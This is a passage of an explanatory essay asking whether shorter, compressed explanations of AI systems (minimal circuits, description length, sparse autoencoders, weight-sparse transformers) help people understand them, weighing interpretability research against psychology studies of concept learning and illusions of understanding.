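# Do people understand compressed explanations of AI systems better?

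## What a compressed explanation is and how understanding is measured

A compressed explanation is a description of an AI system that is as short as possible while staying accurate to a set tolerance. It may describe what the system does. For example, "the model refuses anyone who earns less than a certain amount" summarizes many loan decisions. It may instead describe how the system works inside, as a wiring diagram of a dozen parts can do for one small skill of a language model. A large language model has billions of parameters, which are unlabeled numbers adjusted during training. People who must approve the model for some use, restrict it or stop it cannot read all these numbers, so they need a shorter description.

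Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have built many tools for describing these computations, and some of the tools use the length of the description to measure how understandable it is. Whether people understand a shorter description better depends on the reader as well as the text, so answering the question requires measuring the explanation's length and accuracy as well as what a reader can do with it.

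### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A neural network consists of components arranged in layers. The main components of a language model are neurons, which each turn the numbers they receive into a single new number, and attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, treats the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that together carry out one behaviour.

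Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe an unusually small circuit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. Quoted text in Python can open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same one. The circuit that picks the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the earliest layer, one neuron activates at an opening mark of either kind, and another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the point where the text must close. The sign of that value determines which mark the model produces.

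Researchers measure what a component contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its activity with a stand-in and observing how the output changes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares several stand-ins. Mean ablation uses the component's average activity over many inputs, resample ablation uses its activity on a different input, and optimal ablation uses a constant tuned to disturb the model's output as little as possible. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating only the circuit breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

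Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, or any other explanation, reproduces what the full model does. One common score works with margins, where a margin is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the strongest wrong one:

$$F = \frac{\bar m_C - \bar m_\varnothing}{\bar m_M - \bar m_\varnothing}$$

Here $\bar m_M$ is the full model's average margin, $\bar m_C$ is the circuit's, and $\bar m_\varnothing$ is the average margin with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the model's average margin scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0. Zhang and colleagues applied the score to a circuit of 26 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to identify which of two people named in a sentence is the recipient of an action. The circuit scored 0.956 under mean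 ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was used. Because the score compares averages, it can be close to 1 even when the circuit and the model disagree on particular inputs. In small circuits, those tend to be the inputs that the model gets wrong.

### Minimality

A minimal circuit is the smallest circuit found that still performs the behaviour to a set tolerance. As an optimisation problem:

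$$\min_{C \subseteq G} |E(C)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(C) \le \tau$$

Here $G$ is the graph of the full network, $|E(C)|$ is the number of edges in the circuit $C$, $\ell(C)$ is the circuit's error on the task with everything outside it ablated, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. Gao and colleagues set the tolerance at a loss of 0.15. On the usual logarithmic scale, a model that always gave the right completion a probability of 86 per cent would have about this loss. Their search deletes nodes along with the edges attached to them, and they report the number of edges left.

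The definition says "found" because each extra component doubles the number of possible circuits, so nobody can check them all. A greedy search that tries removing components one at a time stops at a circuit from which no single component can be removed. That circuit may still contain two components whose effects cancel and which could be removed together. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls the stopping point "locally minimal" and reserves "subset-minimal" for a circuit with no removable group of any size. It proves that in infinitely many cases the greedy searches it studies never reach a subset-minimal circuit, so when a paper reports a minimal circuit, a smaller one may well exist. Finding even a locally minimal circuit can take a number of tests that grows with the square of the network's size.

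### Description length and the loan model

Circuit size is a count of parts. Description length is a count of bits, and it includes the bits needed to put the explanation's mistakes right. The idea goes back to Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives its two-part form, which in the notation used here is:

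$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

$H$ is the hypothesis, here the explanation, and $D$ is the data, here the AI system's decisions. $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the explanation. $L(D \mid H)$ is the number of further bits needed to recover every decision exactly, for someone who already has the explanation. The best explanation has the smallest sum $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$.

The sum needs both terms. Without $L(H)$, the best explanation would be a list of every case, and without $L(D \mid H)$, it would be empty. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks selected with and without the length term. On a toy fragment of English, a network selected for fit alone, under a generous cap on size, grew to 2,625 bits and ended 39 per cent off the best possible test score. A network selected on the sum took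 414 bits and came within 2 per cent. This is a good argument for using the sum to guard against memorising, but the experiment involved no human readers.

Suppose a bank's model has approved or refused 1,000 loan applications, and an analyst wants to describe its decisions. The analyst could use a single rule about income, or four rules covering income, debts, missed payments and time in work. Either description "misses" a case when its answer differs from the model's decision, whether or not the model was right about the applicant.

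| | One rule | Four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to state the rules | 10 | 60 |
| Cases missed, out of 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Bits to list the missed cases | about 282 | about 78 |
| Total | about 292 | about 138 |

There are $\binom{1000}{50}$ ways to choose 50 missed cases from 1,000, so identifying the right set takes $\log_2 \binom{1000}{50} \approx 282$ bits. Each decision is either an approval or a refusal, so identifying a missed case is enough to correct it. Stating the number of missed cases would add at most ten bits to each column and leave the order unchanged. The longer rule set compresses the decisions much better, because the short rule's errors take so many bits to correct.

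The result depends on how many cases there are to describe. With 100 applications and the same error rates, the single rule misses 5 cases and totals about 36 bits, while the four rules miss 1 and total about 67, so the single rule now gives the shorter description. Adding fifty bits of rules shortens the total only if it saves more than fifty bits of exceptions.

The search for a minimal circuit handles exceptions differently. It looks for the shortest rule set that stays within a chosen tolerance for disagreement, and exceptions within that tolerance don't count against a rule set. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the analyst would choose the single rule because it is shorter, even though it gets 50 applicants' decisions wrong. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the analyst would choose the four rules. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore decides in advance how many exceptions can be left out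 of the explanation the reader sees.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) choose the tolerance deliberately. They start from the two-part formula, with the explanation as the hypothesis and the model's behaviour as the data, and treat the second term as a measure of how much correction the explanation needs. They then separate the terms and minimise the explanation's complexity while requiring a minimum level of faithfulness, because an interpreter has access to the whole model and no noisy data to allow for. This is reasonable as engineering, but it means that two explanations described as "maximally compressed" may have been selected by quite different criteria.

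Compressed explanations also differ in what they describe. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active items from a large learned dictionary, shortens the description of that activity. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, shorten the description of the parameters that matter on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, and they call the length they minimise "merely a proxy measure" for it. In their example of how such a proxy can go wrong, each input in the training data has its own component, which reproduces the model's output on that input and does nothing elsewhere. Every output then has a one-component explanation, but the full set of components is a giant lookup table that contains no information about how the model works.

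### A ladder of measures

A count of bits measures the length of a code, and Gauderis and colleagues themselves warn that a concise description need not be easy for a human to interpret. Testing whether people understand a description requires experiments, which measure very different things and call them all understanding. The measures below are ordered from the easiest to collect to the closest to what an overseer needs.

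| Measure | What the study asks of the reader | With the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Say which explanation you like or trust more | Picks the single rule over the four |
| Felt understanding | Rate how well you understand the system | Gives "6 out of 7" |
| Comprehension questions | Answer questions about the explanation's content | States correctly which incomes the rule covers |
| Prediction on new or altered inputs | Say what the system will output | Predicts the decision for a new applicant, or for the same applicant with more debt |
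| Error detection | Say whether an output is wrong | Spots the refusal of someone who would have repaid |
| Quality of decision | Make a choice that has consequences | Overrules the refusal, or takes the model out of use |

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) defines a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. The study tested this in two ways. In forward simulation, participants study examples of the model's behaviour and then predict its output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict what the model will do with an edited version of that input. Participants made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so that only the explanations could account for a gain. This comparison was needed because, before seeing any explanation, people already predicted the model correctly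 about 63 per cent of the time on film reviews and 71 per cent on records of people's incomes. Hase and Bansal also balanced the items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that participants couldn't score well by working out the true answer and ignoring the model.

Ratings did not track this ability. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Hase and Bansal point out that this result, from 32 students, does not rule out a modest link. But it does not justify using ratings in place of the test.

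Comprehension and prediction scores can differ for a simpler reason. Comprehension is scored against the explanation, and prediction against the model's actual decisions. Someone who applies the single loan rule perfectly will still mispredict the model on 50 of the 1,000 applications. Learning the rule better makes errors on those 50 more likely, because the rule and the model disagree there.

Predicting a system is also different from catching its mistakes. A reader may know which applicants the loan model will refuse without knowing which of them would have repaid. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of task. In one online experiment, participants saw photographs of meals and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a given percentage. The researchers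 told them the true percentage. In another experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation available. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations were either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

People preferred and trusted the similar meals in the prediction task but the ingredient lists in the decision task, so the prediction task did not show which explanation they would favour when making decisions. Yet in the decision task they were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues had expected the two tasks to give different results, because a prediction task forces people to study the AI, while someone making a decision can glance at the explanation and move on. Their result also shows that an explanation can do worse on a low rung of the ladder and better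 on a higher one.

Catching errors is only part of deciding well. A loan officer who catches most of the wrong refusals may also overturn many correct ones, and whether the bank and its customers are better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A score on any measure of understanding also doesn't necessarily carry over from one group of readers to another. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to an expert in the field where the system is used, and vice versa.

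## The view that the shortest accurate description is the easiest to understand

Nobody can keep billions of parameters in mind, or even a thousand loan decisions, so anyone who understands them must remember something smaller, along with a way to work out the rest. The view that shorter descriptions are easier to understand starts from this observation. Its proponents argue that if two descriptions of a model are equally accurate, the shorter one gives the reader less to remember, and that it can only be shorter because it captures more of the model's regularities. Philosophers and psychologists were making versions of this argument well before anyone applied it to neural networks.

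### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld gives the argument its most general form in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). He notes that one of his logic students, right after cramming for an exam, may be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he has not memorised. Yet Wilkenfeld understands logic and the student does not, because Wilkenfeld can rebuild the derivation whenever he needs it from a few basic facts, some rules and some rough strategies. By contrast, a fellow graduate student memorised a whole proof to write it out quickly in an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten even one fairly trivial step.

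On this account, one person understands a thing better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description length. Wilkenfeld measures this length with the two-part sum $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$. What counts as useful depends on the setting. A logic examiner, for example, does not care which fonts the textbook uses. In Wilkenfeld's economics example, someone who remembers a few principles of supply and demand can predict roughly what oil prices will do when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast, while storing very little information about the actual economy.

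One might object that the understanding comes entirely from the useful predictions and that compression adds nothing. Wilkenfeld replies that understanding has to carry over to new cases, so it matters how much a person can produce from how little, and compression measures this ratio. He also considers the worry that science often explains simple things by complicated ones, as when physicists explain heat flow by the motion of huge numbers of molecules. He answers that nobody who understands heat has all those molecules in mind. Whatever they do have in mind fits in a human head, so it must be simpler than the thing it is about.

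That answer shows that understanding a complicated thing always involves some compression, but not that more compression always adds understanding, and Wilkenfeld doesn't think it does. If a proof happens to contain a string of similar symbols, a quick rule for that string would shorten the record of the proof without helping anyone understand it. He therefore counts only compression that a person could use to rebuild the information. This condition matters a good deal for AI, because a short description meets it only if the reader can unpack the description. An engineer who knows what an attention head does can work out a lot from a diagram with a dozen parts, but a loan officer probably can't.

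*Compressing Graphs* (2023), a later paper in the same line of work, combines compression with the older idea that understanding means seeing how facts are connected. It models what a person understands as a compressible network of linked facts. Arguments of this kind rest largely on intuitions about cases. Wilkenfeld says this of his own argument and hopes that more empirical work will eventually justify his account.

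### Category learning

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, a 2000 paper by the psychologist Jacob Feldman, reports experiments in which people learned to recognise imaginary species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. For 10 to 20 seconds, participants saw a single screen showing which amoebas belonged to a species and which did not, but Feldman never told them the rule. They then saw all the amoebas one at a time, in random order, and pressed a button to say whether each belonged.

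Suppose the amoebas differ only in shape, nucleus size and nucleus shade, with two options for each, so there are eight of them. One species consists of the four with a large nucleus. Another consists of the four whose nucleus is large or dark but not both (an exclusive-or rule). Shape makes no difference to either species.

| Nucleus | Member under the one-feature rule? | Member under the exclusive-or rule? |
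|---|---|---|
| Large and dark | Yes | No |
| Large and light | Yes | Yes |
| Small and dark | No | Yes |
| Small and light | No | No |

Write $L$ for a large nucleus, $D$ for a dark one and $R$ for a round one, with a bar for the opposite and $\lor$ for "or". A complete list of members mentions a feature 12 times for either species, but the two lists shrink by different amounts:

$$LDR \lor LD\bar R \lor L\bar D R \lor L\bar D \bar R = L$$

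$$L\bar D R \lor L\bar D \bar R \lor \bar L D R \lor \bar L D \bar R = L\bar D \lor \bar L D$$

The formula for the one-feature species can be shortened to a single mention of a feature. The formula for the exclusive-or species can't be shortened below four mentions, because knowing the size doesn't help the learner unless they also know the shading. Feldman called the length of the shortest equivalent formula the Boolean complexity of a category and proposed that it determines how hard the category is to learn. Across 41 types of category, accuracy fell as the formula got longer. People also did better when the species contained the smaller share of the amoebas. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013), a review of the field, attributes almost 20 per cent of the variation to the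 species' share of the amoebas, which leaves roughly 30 per cent for formula length.

Thirty per cent is a lot for a single number to explain in psychology, and the idea also held up outside strictly logical categories. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) tested a wide range of two-dimensional categories, from regular to highly irregular, and found that description length gave a good account of how well people learned them.

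Feldman had found his formulas by approximate methods, and some were not the shortest possible. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, applied a more systematic procedure to six categories that psychologists have used as a benchmark since 1961. The lengths of the resulting shorter formulas no longer predicted the categories' order of difficulty for people. The corrected lengths below come from Goodwin and Johnson-Laird.

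| Category | I (one feature) | II (exclusive-or) | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people | Easiest | Second | About equal | About equal | About equal | Hardest |
| Feldman's length | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Corrected length | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

After the correction, the one-feature rule is still shorter than the exclusive-or rule. But the exclusive-or rule is now the same length as the rule for category III, which people find harder, and the three categories that people find about equally hard have rules of three different lengths.

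A description's length also depends on the vocabulary allowed. Feldman allowed only "and", "or" and "not". If "one or the other but not both" counts as a single connective, the exclusive-or rule needs just two mentions, and Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the predictions then become much worse. The choice of language matters when there are only eight amoebas to describe. It matters much less for a large dataset, as defenders of description length usually reply, because defining an extra word then adds little to the total length.

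People do not seem to describe rules in Feldman's vocabulary of "and", "or" and "not". In an experiment that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe, participants worked out which positions of three switches turned on a light and then put the rule into words. Only 2 per cent of their descriptions were minimal formulas. One rule that every theory had predicted would be hard was easy, because people noticed that the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off". In Feldman's vocabulary, that rule takes six mentions of the switches, so the participants were compressing, but in a richer language than his theory uses.

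Goodwin and Johnson-Laird prefer to count mental models, the separate possibilities a person must keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. The one-feature rule needs one model and the exclusive-or rule needs two. This count explains 57 per cent of the variation in Feldman's data, a little more than his two factors together. But it also measures what remains after simplification, so the result is stronger evidence against Feldman's particular formulas than against the general idea that people find compressible things easier.

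A reader must also be able to see the features that the formula mentions. *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning* (Kurtz, 2005) used objects whose features are harder to distinguish from one another. With these objects, the exclusive-or rule lost its usual advantage over category IV, whose members have most of the typical features.

In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published alongside Feldman's paper, Chater (2000) called the result important within a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise. It also doesn't directly apply to explanations of AI systems. Feldman compared different categories, each with its own shortest formula, while an interpretability researcher must choose between two descriptions of the same model. His participants also learned from examples and never read a formula. The experiments suggest that a model with simple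 regularities will be easier to learn about than one without them, but they don't show whether cutting a given explanation from four sentences to one will help the reader.

### Turning length into a method

Researchers adopted description length partly for practical reasons. Human ratings of an explanation are slow to collect, and a training procedure cannot use them directly to adjust a network. Description length is measured in bits, which are easy to count. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used it to choose between sparse autoencoders.

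The usual practice is to prefer the autoencoder with the fewest active dictionary items, for a given level of accuracy. Taken to the extreme, this leads to a dictionary with a separate item for every possible input, so that only one item is ever active and it explains nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead imagine sending the model's activity to a friend. The friend receives the dictionary once, and then a message for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. The dictionary counts towards the description length, but with enough data the messages make up most of it. Each message must say which items are active and how strongly, so its length is at most about

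$$L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active items, $B$ is the number of bits needed to state an item's strength and $D$ is the size of the dictionary. One published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 items, of which about 65 are active on each token. At 7 bits for each strength, the message takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activity values at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

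A dictionary with one item for every possible passage of 128 tokens would need about 2,006 bits by the same formula. The paper prints 13,993, the number you get by multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The autoencoder has the shortest message either way, but the comparison is unfair because it recovers only 93 per cent of the variance in the activity, while the alternatives lose nothing. These figures also leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary once, which would be an enormous number for the dictionary of passages.

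Tests on images of handwritten digits gave a more intuitive result. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that were equally accurate. The items looked like whole digits copied from the training data when very few were active at once, and like small fragments when many were. The autoencoder with the shortest description had items resembling pen strokes, which could appear in several digits. Most people would probably describe a handwritten digit in terms of strokes too, so cases like this make the view attractive.

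Even here, the researchers did not rely on length alone but also required that a reader be able to understand each item separately and then add up the explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 items has more than 300 million pairs, and nobody could check how each pair interacts. The requirement reflects the limits of human working memory, which the bit count does not measure. It rules out some decoding methods in which the effect of one item depends on the others, however short a message those methods might allow.

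Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, placed this work in a broader framework of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They wanted a principled way to choose between rival accounts, because two research teams had studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that each looked valid but contradicted one another. Simplicity is among the virtues they rate most highly, and they cite Wilkenfeld for the link between compression and comprehension. They distinguish several ways of measuring it:

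- Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions. Psychologists divide this count further, into the causes an explanation names and the causes it leaves unexplained.
- Conciseness is the number of bits needed to state the explanation.
- Complexity, in the technical sense due to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.

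Counting rules and counting bits can give different results. In the loan example, a rule about income and a list of fifty applicants' names each count as one rule, but the list takes far more bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability still lacks a settled measure of simplicity.

They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would improve them. For an explanation $E$, they look for a local maximum of

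$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. If both terms are in bits, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. An explanation is then hard to vary when no small change to it shortens the total description. However, the framework prizes such explanations as a guide to truth. A true explanation could still be hard going for the person who has to read it.

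Of the methods they compare, Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to guarantee a minimum level of accuracy. A program called a verifier calculates this minimum from the model's weights and the explanation. A good explanation brings the minimum closer to the model's true accuracy, or lets the verifier calculate it with less computation.

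Suppose a loan model makes its decisions from 20 yes-or-no answers. Without an explanation, a verifier would have to run the model on all 1,048,576 combinations. If, according to the explanation, only three answers matter, and the verifier can confirm from the weights that the other 17 have no effect, it only has to run eight. If the other answers have a slight effect, the verifier must assume the worst about borderline cases, which weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations of a model's mechanism gave tighter guarantees and shorter proofs. This is a rigorous test of whether a short explanation is accurate. Advocates of small circuits similarly point out that a small enough circuit can be tested exhaustively. But nobody has yet found how to get useful guarantees for much larger models, and compact proofs are read by computers rather than people.

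Another approach is to compress the model's parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it in 2026 to a small language model with 67 million parameters in four layers. They wrote each of its weight matrices, the grids of numbers that transform activity from one stage to the next, as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c \vec U_c \vec V_c^{\top}$$

Each term responds to one pattern of incoming activity, $\vec V_c$, and produces one pattern of outgoing activity, $\vec U_c$. Training pushes the model to need as few terms as possible on any given input. It also requires that removing any combination of the other terms leave the output almost unchanged, and an adversarial search looks for combinations that break this rule. This requirement is meant to rule out the giant lookup table, but the decomposition only partly meets it. Removing supposedly unneeded terms changed the output drastically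 once the adversary had searched for long enough.

Bushnaq and colleagues agree that interpretability requires a minimum description length, but ask "of what kind of description?" Their method lists the few parameters that matter on an input, and that list can be short even when the interactions between the parameters are complicated. They say they have no general measure of how simple a computation is. This makes it hard to equate short with understandable, because several quantities could be minimized and it isn't clear which one the reader needs.

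### A model trained to have short descriptions

All of these methods look for a short description of an existing model. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training models so that they would have short descriptions. Their models resemble GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was not zero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many parts of the network.

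The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For every task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached the target loss of 0.15. They gave each node a switch that, when off, fixed the node at its average activity. An optimiser adjusted all the switches to reduce both errors on the task and the number of active nodes. On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the task.

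The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow by hand. One signal marks where the quotation opened and another marks the type of quotation mark, single or double. An attention head in layer 10 copies the type to the point where the quotation must close. If the code so far is `("hello`, the type signal is positive and the model produces a double mark.

If the code had been `('hello`, the type signal would have been negative and the model would have closed the string with a single quote. A reader who knows this can predict the model's output on code they haven't seen. Gao and colleagues say they are confident the mechanism is right for their task. They also report that only 9 of the 41 edges connecting the main components to the rest of the network belong to this circuit, and that some of the nodes respond to other things in ordinary code.

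The bracket-counting circuit, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges, is the study's best evidence that a short description can be useful. In Python, a list inside another list must end with two closing brackets, while a flat list needs only one. A detector in the circuit activates at each opening bracket, and an attention head averages the detector's value over all the text so far. If the average is above a threshold, a later head makes the model produce two brackets.

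An average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers could see how to make the model fail. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the threshold is 0.15. Over ten tokens, a flat list averages 0.1 and a nested list 0.2, so the threshold separates them correctly. If the nested list is twenty tokens long, its average falls to 0.1 and the model should mistake it for a flat one. The full model, with nothing ablated, did fail to produce the second closing bracket on long nested lists. The researchers also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. The failure on long lists even appeared in dense models of similar ability, which the researchers had not built to be interpretable.

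This counts as prediction on new inputs on the ladder of measures, and the prediction was surprising enough that a lucky guess seems unlikely. But the researchers who made it had also trained the model and extracted the circuit. They chose three circuits because these looked simple, and spent roughly a researcher-day on each, removing leftover nodes by hand, working out what the others did and testing those interpretations. They claim only a partial interpretation of the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

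Gao and colleagues write that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability", so they inspected circuits by hand as well as counting edges. The sixteen-fold reduction describes the network, and the study did not test whether it makes the circuits easier to understand. That would require giving some readers a small circuit and others a circuit sixteen times larger, then comparing how well they predict the model's behavior.

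It is also unclear whether short descriptions will exist for the models that matter most. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They have begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with translations between the two. In one test, changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model sharply raised the dense model's probability of producing the other quotation mark. The researchers concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

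### The conjecture about capable systems

Gauderis and colleagues (2026) adopt a conjecture from earlier work in the philosophy of interpretability that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system, provided the system has learned explanatory knowledge that is not too complex. The reasoning is that a model becomes good at a task by exploiting regularities in the world, and people often use the same regularities to understand the task. Compression should remove the redundant machinery and leave these regularities exposed. In a purely theoretical paper, *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Zhang and Liu (2025) similarly argue that one kind of network they designed will have explainable internal representations if it represents its data in the fewest possible bits.

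Gauderis and colleagues are careful about where the reader comes in. They divide the cost of an explanation into two parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{rep}} + L_{\text{int}}$$

$L_{\text{rep}}$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model's parts and how they connect. $L_{\text{int}}$ is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to concepts the interpreter already has, and it varies between interpreters. Compressing the model improves the explanation only if $L_{\text{rep}}$ falls by at least as much as $L_{\text{int}}$ rises. If a new decomposition shortens the description by 100 bits but uses parts so unfamiliar that relating them to human concepts takes 150 more bits, the explanation is worse.

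Researchers can compute $L_{\text{rep}}$, but nobody has a good way to measure $L_{\text{int}}$. Gauderis and colleagues therefore propose choosing a code for $L_{\text{rep}}$ that gives shorter lengths to the structures they expect people to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that if the code ranks structures by how hard people find them, compression can never make the explanation worse. The proof is sound, but a sceptic would mainly doubt that the code ranks structures this way. They say that their formal results do not depend on the conjecture being true.

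They did not test any readers. One attraction of their approach is that it can score explanations without "subjective human involvement". As practical evidence that compression tends to give interpretable results, they cite earlier studies, including the one by Gao and colleagues, in which the people who found the circuits also interpreted them.

The conjecture also holds only if readers can unpack a short description, and ordinary measures of complexity don't count the work this takes. "The first thousand decimal digits of pi" is a short and accurate description of a thousand digits, but a reader still can't say what the eight-hundredth digit is without a long calculation or a computer. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that these measures assume unlimited computing capacity and so model humans poorly. They suggest replacing them with a measure designed for observers who can do only a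 limited amount of computation.

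## The view that short explanations mislead, and the view that the right length depends on the reader

A description like "the first thousand decimal digits of pi" has an obvious gap, but most short explanations have gaps that are harder to notice. "The model refuses people with low incomes" sounds complete and gives the reader no reason to suspect exceptions. Some critics of compression argue that brevity affects how convincing an explanation is without making it more informative. Others think the best length depends on what the reader wants to know and how easily they can check the answer.

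### Illusions of understanding in science

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that AI tools will make scientists more prone to illusions of understanding, in which people are wrong about how well they understand something. They cite experiments in which people preferred explanations that were simple, broad, quantitative or reductive (explaining a thing by its smaller parts). Reductive and quantitative explanations also tend to make people feel that they understand, but people who feel this way do not always understand. A minimal circuit is simple, quantitative and reductive, so it may well give readers this feeling whether or not they understand it.

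Trust in experts can have a similar effect. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett describe, people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon more highly after hearing that scientists understood it well, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Someone who reads an interpretability researcher's one-line summary could likewise mistake the researcher's knowledge for their own.

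*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists nine illusions that affect scientists. One is that causes have simple descriptions. Another is that a model that predicts something well must reveal its cause. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but his verbal explanation was wrong and would have led to wrong answers on slight variants of the problem.

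They also use Canadian figures from the 1970s on the average number of children per family to show how easily people misread simple statistics.

| Language spoken at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

A reader who sees only the last column will conclude that English-speaking families were larger. Yet French-speaking families were larger both in Quebec and outside it. Families in Quebec were smaller in general, and 85.3 per cent of the French-speaking families lived there, against 6.1 per cent of the English-speaking ones:

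$$0.853 \times 1.80 + 0.147 \times 2.14 \approx 1.85 \qquad 0.061 \times 1.64 + 0.939 \times 1.97 \approx 1.95$$

Both national averages are correct, but cutting four numbers to two has reversed the comparison, and a reader who sees only the shorter version can't tell. A defender of compression could fairly reply that the averages describe the provinces inaccurately, so they would fail any strict tolerance for error in describing them. This reply works only if whoever set the tolerance knew that the provinces mattered.

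Shiffrin and colleagues add that people tend to stop looking for a better account once they have a plausible one. They suspect that scientists are more likely to admit the limits of their understanding when a subject is obviously complex than when it looks simple. Even scientists' own notes can reinforce an illusion, because the notes are brief and the scientists have forgotten the details by the time they reread them.

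This makes it plausible that brevity hides gaps, but neither work tested explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations are not necessarily safer, because Shiffrin and colleagues also find illusions of understanding around models that are far from short. These include large language models, which can predict so successfully that people think they understand the models.

### A test of longer and shorter rules

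*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) tests the effect of length. It first separates three things that people often call interpretability. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but hard to justify.

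Short descriptions are not always comprehensible. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow a joke about directions that tell a driver to take every left turn except those onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named for a president. Such directions might compress a route very well, but drivers would not want to follow them.

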